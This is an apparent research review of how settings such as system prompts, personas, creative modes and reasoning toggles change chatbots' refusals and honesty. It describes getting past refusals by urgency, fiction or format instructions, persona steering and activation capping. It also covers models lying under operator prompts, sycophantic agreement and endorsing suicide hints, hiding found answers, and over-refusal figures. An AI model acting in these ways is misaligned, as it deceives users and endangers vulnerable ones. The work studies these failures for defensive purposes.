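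Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since its own tests show that Claude can behave much better with the app's prompt. But those tests measured harmful and sensitive conversations, and telling a model to be careful about self-harm won't prevent a factual mistake like a wrong registration deadline.

A missing search tool could explain many outdated answers, because a model's training data ends at some point (May 2026 for Opus 5) and election details can change afterwards. Anthropic says that Claude can find current information when web search is enabled, and it used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether election questions triggered a search. But the IFPG researchers collected about 1.57 million citations from 152,000 answers, or roughly ten per answer, so most of the products must have been using outside sources. That average covers all seven products, so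 it doesn't show whether Claude was using them.

IFPG's comparison is the more direct evidence because it covered the same product through both the API and the app. However, it was an internal check, and "comparable" could mean that the API and the app made mistakes equally often, but not the same mistakes. Based on what both sides have said, IFPG has the stronger argument about Claude's overall error rate, but publishing the paired answers would make it much more convincing.

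The general finding doesn't depend on Claude. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of chatbot responses to general English questions about the election. Most of the flawed responses were incomplete or unclear, but 12% of all responses were outdated or inaccurate, which is close to IFPG's 13.9%. The two studies used different questions, so the match may be partly coincidence.

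#### When a refusal lasts for one message

NPR also ran its own small test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates. Reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent worried about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. They tried Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

All five chatbots declined at first, so a test that stopped at the first answer would have recorded a 100% refusal rate. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none had given one to the independent.

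It's debatable whether these lists were a safety failure. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and matching candidates to a voter's stated views is arguably just help with research. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. But Grok contradicted itself when it said that it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for and then supplied "a simple, quick list". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

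Anthropic also said it had recently updated the default instructions on claude.ai to improve answers to requests for voting advice. This may well have helped people who use the app, but it wouldn't change a voter guide that another company had built on the API unless that company wrote similar instructions.

### Modes that users choose from a menu

Many products let users change the assistant's behaviour with one click. ChatGPT has personality presets, Grok has offered modes with looser limits, and writing apps often have a creative mode. Users can't tell from a mode's name what it changes. A creative mode could add a few lines to the system prompt, raise the temperature, switch to a different model or use a weaker filter.

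Raising the temperature within the usual range barely changes a model's average refusal rate, but adding a character to the system prompt can change it a lot, at least in open-weight models. Commercial presets may be safe, since their developers can adjust them before release, but testing the default assistant can't show that they are. Anthropic's results for harmful requests to Opus 5, for example, cover the bare API and the standard claude.ai prompt, neither of which includes a user-chosen style or character.

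#### Permissive by design or by accident

A mode for adult fiction should write violent scenes that the default assistant would tone down. Counting those scenes as safety failures would make the mode look dangerous when it is working as intended. The risk is that the mode also becomes more permissive about things its operator never meant to allow.

Testers can separate the two if the operator first states what the mode is supposed to permit. They can then compare it with the default mode on requests inside and outside that permission. These figures are invented:

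| Request | Default mode | Adult fiction mode | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a graphic fight scene | Complies 30% of the time | Complies 95% of the time | Intended |
| Give working bomb instructions as part of a story | Complies 1% of the time | Complies 1% of the time | No change |
| Respond to a user who stops the story and mentions suicide | Appropriate 95% of the time | Appropriate 75% of the time | Unintended |

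A single safety score for this mode would combine all three rows. It would mostly depend on how many fight scenes the testers included, and could easily hide the problem in the third row, the only one that needs fixing.

Mythos is also permissive by design, but Anthropic checks who gets it, whereas no one checks who selects a mode from a public menu. Someone whose request is refused in the default mode can try again in the permissive one, so for a determined user, the product is only as safe as its least safe mode. Other users, such as a lonely teenager, may stay with one companion character for months, and their safety depends on how that character handles a crisis. An average over all the modes would not show how safe the product is for either kind of user.

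### Fiction and mock-ups

Creative modes deserve particular attention because fiction is already a weak point. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, a story or role-play. The model was more willing to produce content for these requests than for those where the user's harmful intent was clearer.

Both framings have many legitimate uses. A novelist needs convincing criminals, and a security trainer may need a sample phishing email. But some text works just as well outside the story or the training material. A villain's threat in a thriller harms nobody, but a phishing email written "for a training slide" can be sent to a real victim.

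The clustering doesn't by itself show that fiction makes the model less safe, because people who write adversarial tests often use fictional framings. If most of the difficult requests were stories, most of the failures would be too. The hate speech experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues can't isolate the effect of fiction, because it added a persona and a fictional frame at the same time. To isolate it, testers would have to send the same harmful request plainly and inside a story, several times each, and compare how often the model gives usable help.

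A creative mode could make the problem worse even if its system prompt contains no instructions about safety. If the prompt tells the model that everything in the conversation is fiction, even a plainly worded request comes with the fictional framing that Opus 5 handled badly. The user doesn't have to invent a pretext and may not realise there is one. Sending the same pair of requests once in the default mode and once in the creative mode would show whether this happens.

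## Does honesty carry over from one setting to another?

Honesty carries over only partly. A system prompt can get a model to assert something it has identified as false in its own reasoning trace, and a warm persona can make a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Switching reasoning on or off made much less difference in one large experiment, where four models gave impossible statistics almost the same weight as valid ones in both modes.

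Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It might have learned the wrong fact, in which case it is confidently wrong but not dishonest. It might normally answer "Canberra" but answer "Sydney" because a system prompt told it to, which looks like lying. Or it might answer "Sydney" because the user said so first, which researchers call sycophancy (agreeing in order to please). A test that only counts wrong answers can't distinguish these cases. The tester also has to know how the model answers when neither a system prompt nor a user is pushing it toward an answer.

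### Lying under instruction

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built 1,500 test cases around this idea. Each case concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the fact, for example while drafting a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. Separately, the tester asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the model's answers are consistent.
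3. A judge works out which position the model took each time, and a program compares them.

The model lies when its statement under pressure differs from the belief shown by its neutral answers, and it is inaccurate when that belief is false. "Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently without pressure, so the test doesn't depend on whether language models can believe things as people do.

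MASK compares one model in two situations, and its lie rate works like a flip rate for factual statements. The honesty score is one minus the lie rate, so dodging the question counts the same as answering honestly. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46%. Claude therefore dodged, refused or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

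MASK doesn't count a refusal as a lie, so a setting that makes a model refuse more could raise its honesty score without making its statements any truer. The overlap between honesty and refusal is especially large for one of MASK's six kinds of pressure prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this kind as a test of whether the model willingly produces misinformation on request. MASK wouldn't treat declining to write a hoax article, for example, as lying.

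#### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic ran 904 public MASK prompts on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. The model was honest less often than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Mythos Preview's results, reports a score of 95.4% for that model.

Anthropic attributes the drop to system prompts. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write what these prompts called for, including claims that the Moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. It recognised in its reasoning traces that the claims were false but wrote them anyway, partly because of the system prompt and partly because it considered the requested text "low-harm".

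That judgement may be fine in a comedy app but is much worse in a homework helper. Either way, an operator can't assume that a model which debunks the Moon-landing hoax theory by default will still do so under the operator's own instructions.

By contrast, Anthropic's automated audit, which ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier models, less sycophantic, and less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. The two results are compatible because the audit scores unprompted deception, while MASK pushes the model towards a falsehood. Mythos 5.1 seems to deceive less on its own initiative but to follow an operator's false script more readily, so a test with no system prompt would have found only the improvement.

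A third test measured whether models withhold information from the user, which MASK does not cover. Anthropic gave the models coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the project files. Mythos 5.1 used such an answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so more often, although it did better on MASK. The samples were small, but how models rank on one kind of honesty need not match how they rank on another. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the model's honesty results "a mixed bag, overall a net regression".

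### Is a false statement in a role a lie?

Ren and colleagues define a lie as requiring an intention to make someone believe the statement, but their procedure doesn't check for that intention. Instead, they tried to build it into the scenarios and left out obvious fiction, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this is enough. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his eyes on the President. MASK would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction, and point out that an actor who says false things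 on stage isn't trying to fool the audience.

They also asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of them far less plausible than a comparison set of prompts from real users. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, it often answered that the author was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted these judgements, so the results don't establish that the models recognise the scenarios as artificial when nobody asks.

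Another objection is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, the model nearly always dropped MASK's roles when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believes it is Qwen in that conversation, its false statement about its identity is a mistake, not a lie, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

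The second objection doesn't apply to Mythos 5.1, because it recognised the claims as false in its reasoning traces. The first objection, that the scenarios seemed artificial, might apply. But other recent Claude models took the same test, and if they also found the scenarios artificial, that can't be the whole reason Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

#### Judging by the default assistant

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, choose a definition that avoids the question of intent. A model lies when it contradicts what it consistently says as the default assistant, even if the statement fits its role. Their reason is practical: the user sees the same false content whatever caused it.

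The disagreement comes partly from different purposes. Smith and colleagues want to catch models that scheme against their developers, and a model that plays a flat-earther because it was told to is a poor example of that. For product safety, whether the user knows about the role matters more. A user may well be misled if an app gives the assistant a flat-earther persona without saying so, but not if they asked for that persona themselves to practise debating. Both cases count as lies under the default-assistant definition, so a rate based on it would overstate how often users are deceived.

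#### Lie detectors that fail in character

von Klinski and colleagues used their definition to test lie detectors. These are probes, like the one that predicted refusals from the start of a reasoning trace. The researchers gave three open-weight models 15 personas whose beliefs clash with the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard. They collected 8,916 true and false answers and ran eight earlier detectors on them.

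The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the detector ranks every true answer above every false one, and 0.5 is chance.

| How the detector was built | Each answer under its original prompt | All answers under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| From role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| From instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 |
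| By asking "Did you lie?" afterwards | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| New detector by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For the first column of scores, all the true answers came from the default assistant and all the false ones from a persona, so a detector could do well just by recognising the persona prompt. For the second, the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, so recognising it no longer helped. Three of the earlier detectors then scored below chance (the table shows two of them).

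A further experiment used questions with a formatting rule, such as putting the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and paired a correct answer that broke the rule with a wrong answer that followed it. Nearly all the earlier detectors rated the wrong answers as more truthful, so they seem to have been detecting obedience to instructions. Telling the truth and following instructions usually go together for a default assistant, but an assistant told to play a flat-earther follows its instructions by giving the false answer.

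An operator who tests a lie detector only on the default assistant could therefore lose its protection after adding a persona. But the study can't show how often personas cause falsehoods, because the researchers kept only the questions on which all three models went along with the persona.

### Being wrong with confidence

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic measures this behaviour with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model answers without searching. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts an admission of ignorance as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

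A model can also know more without guessing less. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the benchmark for factual recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance. Higher reasoning effort could similarly raise both the number of correct answers and the number of confident errors. Testers need to measure both rates at each effort level, because the net score could stay the same while both change.

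Temperature should affect factual answers much as it affects refusals. Lowering it makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so the model states known facts more reliably and repeats mistaken beliefs more often. The radiology results of Wind and colleagues fit this, since voting over many samples hardly reduced errors that the models made consistently. Neither change affects honesty, because a random slip isn't an attempt to mislead.

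#### Impossible statistics, with and without reasoning

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice bad evidence. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention, and then gave its own estimate. In the main comparison, one analyst disagreed with the other three and backed the figure with a detailed method and statistics that were sometimes valid and sometimes impossible. In one case, the analyst claimed a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from data on 2,400 accounts, when it should have been nearly 2 points.

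The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others. If the others average 80%, the analyst says 50% and the model settles on 56%, the influence is 0.8. A value of 0 means that the model ignored the analyst, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure.

Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. They report that, in both modes, the influence of impossible statistics was within 0.03 of that of valid ones for every model. Elsewhere in the paper, Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.64 for impossible statistics and 0.72 for valid ones, so it may be slightly too strong to say that both sway that model equally. Qwen's temperature also differed slightly between modes, at 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without.

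Reasoning changed how much a credible-sounding method helped the analyst. In Qwen, the boost over a bare claim was 0.24 with reasoning and 0.11 without. In Haiku, the boost was slightly smaller with reasoning than without.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the chat, Sonnet questioned the margin in only 29% of its reasoning traces, and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. The models rarely caught a subtler flaw in a marketing example, even when shown it alone, so some of the failure is ignorance, which reasoning couldn't be expected to fix.

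Instructions had a bigger effect than the toggle. The researchers added a checklist to the system prompt that named the kinds of flaw to look for. This table, worked out from the reported changes, gives the analyst's influence before and after:

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
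| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism and no real discernment. That seems too harsh. Opus and Sonnet did lose trust in valid statistics, much as a cautious model refuses more benign requests, but they lost much more trust in impossible ones. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model. However, Qwen also trusted the impossible statistics more than before. A real operator also wouldn't know which flaws to put on the checklist.

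### Agreeing to please

The best evidence on friendly personas comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the assistant's replies in real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They compared each warm model with the original version on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and MASK's disinformation prompts.

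The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to the error rate under different conditions.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| An emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
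| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, and the warm one sympathises and agrees. (The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.)

Warmth itself is the likely cause. Models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and maths benchmarks mostly didn't change, which suggests that they still had the knowledge to answer correctly. But the researchers didn't test each model's beliefs separately, as MASK does, so they can't tell which errors were insincere.

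The study's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also tested a warm persona set by the system prompt. Prompting two of the original models to be warm generally had smaller and less consistent effects than training did. Errors still rose by as much as 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 points in Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs. An operator who adds a line about being warm and caring could therefore make an assistant noticeably less reliable, especially with users who are already mistaken.

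### Does honesty change more than refusal?

None of these studies measures honesty and refusal across the same range of settings, so they don't establish which varies more from one setting to another. The closest comparison is a side test by Ibrahim and colleagues. Models they had trained to be warmer made more factual errors than the originals, but refused the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, about as often. This suggests that warmth training reduces honesty but has little effect on refusal.

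Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak. Both findings could be true, because AdvBench consists mostly of blunt requests that models refuse easily and might miss a weakness that a cleverer attack exposes. Cheung and Yang also ask whether the harm comes from warmth itself or from the training conversations. A model trained only on conversations where a warm assistant goes along with the user may learn both behaviours together. Their alternative is to train on conversations where the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm while calming the user.

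Both of these results concern training, and the evidence on prompted personas is even harder to compare. Li and colleagues found that a highly agreeable personality was the only one that didn't weaken refusals in Llama and Gemma, but they didn't check whether the agreeable assistants also agreed with users' mistakes. An operator who chose that persona for its refusal score would still have to test how it responds to users who are wrong.

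## Why can a setting change safety behaviour, and what makes it more stable?

A setting can change safety behaviour because a model has no separate refusal step. Whether it refuses depends on how its answer opens, on patterns in its internal activations, and on the character it is playing, and settings can affect all of these. Developers may also have trained some modes more thoroughly than others, though the evidence for this is indirect. Several remedies make behaviour more stable, but most also make the model refuse more harmless requests or remove a useful feature.

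### How the answer opens

Safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that it had changed the next-token probabilities of Llama and Gemma models much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Even a model without safety training is likely to continue safely if its answer begins with "I cannot". Training can therefore make a model appear safe by teaching it to open with a refusal, without much change to what it would write after a different opening. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) calls this the "alignment depth problem".

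Instructions about the format of an answer can change how the answer begins. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, took 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, and made open-ended versions by removing the options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the open-ended questions, Llama much more often than Qwen. They almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the same question in its open-ended version. The instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop in refusals, and it was equally effective in the system prompt and in the user's message.

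Answering only "B" gives an attacker much less help than a full explanation would. But an operator who tells a model to reply only with a category label, or with yes or no, could unintentionally weaken its refusals.

Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten components of Llama that contributed most to selecting a letter. The probability of opening with a refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random components had almost no effect. So choosing a letter competes with refusing, but switching off these components didn't restore most of the lost refusals.

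*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds showed similar refusal-related activity while processing a harmful request. In the reasoning models, this activity dropped sharply at the first token of the response, which usually belongs to the reasoning trace. Their traces nearly always opened with a word like "Okay", even when the models went on to refuse.

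Ri and colleagues then forced the traces to open with the word "Safety". On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model. The longer opening "Let's think about safety first" helped slightly less.

If safety behaviour depends on how a response opens, that would explain why refusals flip between runs, why rounding errors on a busy server can change them, and why format instructions matter. It could also explain part of the reasoning toggle's effect, since the toggle changes what the model writes first, and Ri and colleagues could often predict the outcome from the first token of the reasoning trace. It doesn't explain conversations that go wrong slowly over many messages, or failures where the model never detects the harm, as happened at low effort with Fu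 and colleagues' scattered requests.

### Directions inside the model

Researchers can partly trace the opening to the model's activations. They find a refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, a method similar to the one Li and colleagues used to find directions for personality traits. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless instructions.

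The format experiment provides another example. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite. In Llama, the open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests.

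In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found separate directions, rather than a single one, for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to give professional advice and to answer questions that are too vague. The similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect.

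Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unmodified Gemma 2 9B refused half of each. When they strengthened the main safety direction, the model refused all 200. When they instead strengthened the direction for incomplete questions, it refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 94% of the benign ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. These were strong interventions, but weaker ones also raised both refusal rates, so a stronger refusal signal makes a model refuse more often without making it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones.

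Recognising harm may be a separate process from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes work that found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, and concluded that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. This fits the responses in which Fu and colleagues' models recognised the harm but still helped, with a warning.

Directions for honesty look less dependable. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction that makes models give in to pressure from users. Removing it reduced this behaviour by about a quarter in one Qwen model and had no effect in a model from another family.

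Refusal directions could help explain the effect of any setting that changes the text a model reads before answering, such as the system prompt, a persona or the reasoning toggle. They can't directly explain the effect of temperature or the seed, because these act only after the model has computed its scores for the next token. But a different random draw can put a different word in the text, which can change later activations.

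### The assistant is also a character

Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to continue text written by many different people and characters. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. If refusing is part of how that character behaves, a setting that moves the model towards another character could weaken refusals even if it includes no instruction about them.

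#### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave researchers a way to measure character with persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, to extract the trait's direction automatically. Developers can use this direction to monitor or suppress the trait.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from single traits to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, with five system prompts and 240 questions for each role. The assistant axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average over all the roles that the model fully played. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant's end of the axis, while ghost, bard and trickster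 lie towards the other end.

A model's position on this axis partly predicts how it will respond to harmful requests. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone didn't make a character dangerous.

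Models can also drift along the axis without an assigned persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the default while helping with coding and writing, but moved away when users confided emotional problems or pressed the models about their consciousness. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it endorsed a distressed user's hints at suicide.

Drift could help explain why Claude's weakest results on the bare API came from long conversations about self-harm. But Anthropic's published comparison covers behaviour, not activations, so the connection is only a possibility.

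#### Refusal downstream of persona

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) is the most direct test of how persona and refusal interact. Zhong and Li extracted a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using instructions to be compliant and instructions to be the opposite. They then pushed each model towards that persona and checked which interventions restored its refusals on StrongREJECT.

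| Condition | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona direction removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona direction removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Random direction removed instead | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Refusal direction added two layers later | 42.8% | 69.6% |

With the persona added, 42% of Llama's responses complied and 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken, so the loss of refusals didn't always lead to harmful help.

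Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but a compliant persona stops it from being expressed. The persona and refusal directions were closer to perpendicular than to opposite, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer failed to restore refusals, while adding it at a late layer partly restored them.

The 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it, largely cancelling their own intervention. The recovery to 85.9% when they removed it two layers later is better evidence, because by then the added persona had affected other parts of the calculation.

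The failure of early refusal addition is also hard to interpret. In Llama, one judge labelled 98% of the resulting answers unsafe, while another found almost nothing harmful in them. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the intervention may have damaged the answers in some other way.

Every run also used the ordinary system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The experiment therefore shows that an internal push towards compliance can block refusals in two small models, but not that a sarcastic or careless persona in an app's system prompt works the same way. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Li and colleagues found that the same personas can rank very differently under prompting and steering.

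If the persona explanation is right, it accounts for the effects of personality presets and creative modes, and for drift in long conversations. It wouldn't explain why a model's behaviour flips between identical runs. It is unknown whether the explanation holds when reasoning is on, because Lu and colleagues switched Qwen's reasoning off.

### Uneven training

A simpler explanation is that developers train some modes more than others. If most safety examples show a default assistant answering directly, the model may have learned less about refusing in character or after a long reasoning trace. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, so they have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

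Language isn't a configuration setting, but it offers a useful comparison. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate assistant axis for Qwen3 32B in each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two English runs. The average similarity was 0.85 for languages that are common on the web and 0.58 for the group least common on the web.

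Uneven training would produce this pattern, but Yoo and colleagues couldn't check what the model was trained on. Chinese is an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 even though the model comes from a Chinese company that probably used plenty of Chinese text. The content of the training may matter as well as the amount.

Extra safety training appears to work for reasoning. STAR-1, a method that retrains a model on examples of safe reasoning, cut the attack success rate of Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 0.3%. This result doesn't show whether the reasoning mode had originally received less safety training than other modes.

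Uneven training could explain why safety behaviour differs between reasoning modes, personas or products. It can't explain why the same request gets different answers in the same configuration, although limited training might leave more requests borderline.

### Training the model in more modes

The obvious remedy for uneven training is to train the neglected modes. Yang and colleagues compared their own method, SafeToken, with three methods that retrain the whole model. Of those three, SafePath teaches the model to begin by thinking about safety, while SafeChain and STAR-1 use examples of safe reasoning. SafeToken leaves the model unchanged and adds one learned artificial token just before the reasoning.

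The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark of requests that only look harmful.

| Method | DeepSeek 8B, attacks | DeepSeek 8B, over-refusal | Qwen3 8B, attacks | Qwen3 8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 5.2% | 39.8% | 1.6% |
| SafeChain | 37.3% | 3.6% | 40.1% | 4.8% |
| SafePath | 0.8% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 9.2% |
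| STAR-1 | 7.8% | 25.2% | 5.5% | 44.8% |
| SafeToken | 23.2% | 11.6% | 16.4% | 11.2% |

With SafePath, the DeepSeek model resisted almost all of these attacks but refused three quarters of the benign requests. On Qwen, the same method cut the attack success rate by 25 points and reduced the model's usefulness much less. STAR-1 gave Qwen the lowest attack success rate but lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 53.5% to 42.9%.

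Safety training can also make a model less safe. On the plainer StrongREJECT requests, SafeChain raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 5.8% to 38.3%, perhaps because it overwrote better training the model already had.

None of these tests varied the persona or the effort level. Training on every combination would take much more work, since 25 personas and five effort levels already make 125 combinations. An alternative is to make refusal less dependent on any one mechanism. *Beyond Surface Alignment* proposes suppressing the refusal direction at random during safety training, so the model has to learn to rebuild a refusal after the opening of its response has gone wrong.

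### Holding the model near its default persona

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the assistant axis. If *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the axis and τ is the minimum, the new activations are

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v measures how assistant-like the activations are. If it is above τ, nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the product has fallen to 3, the formula adds 2 to bring it back to 5.

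In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

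The benchmarks didn't measure over-refusal or the quality of fiction. In one example, the capped Qwen still played its assigned role but refused or redirected the unethical requests, which is the ideal outcome. A novelist who needs a convincing villain might find the cap more restrictive.

A cap could also miss an assistant that stays in character but becomes too obliging. Zhong and Li's compliant direction was almost perpendicular to the assistant axis, with a similarity of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so a model could move a long way towards compliance without triggering the cap.

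The minimum doesn't carry over between languages either. Yoo and colleagues found that a minimum set in English would leave Qwen's ordinary English state unchanged but alter its ordinary state in all 30 other languages. The English axis carried over better, and with strong enough steering towards the assistant, it reduced harmful help in other languages about as much as each language's own axis did.

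Capping intervenes only when the model drifts too far, so it should disrupt the model less than constant steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that steering can damage unrelated abilities, and that the damage varies sharply with the layer and strength. Developers would probably have to recalibrate capping for each model.

### Checking the answer as it is written

A classifier outside the model can check a conversation whatever the persona, temperature or reasoning mode. These settings still change the text it reads, but an instruction for the model to play a villain doesn't apply to the classifier. Classifiers are therefore the most general of the remedies, at least for the harms they cover. For example, a classifier for biological weapons won't stop a friendly persona from agreeing that the Earth is flat.

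Refusals hinder people whose legitimate work resembles dangerous work, as with Claude Fable 5's refusals in *Agents' Last Exam*. A fallback model can do some of the work the first model refuses, but Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's fallback has to continue without the first model's reasoning.

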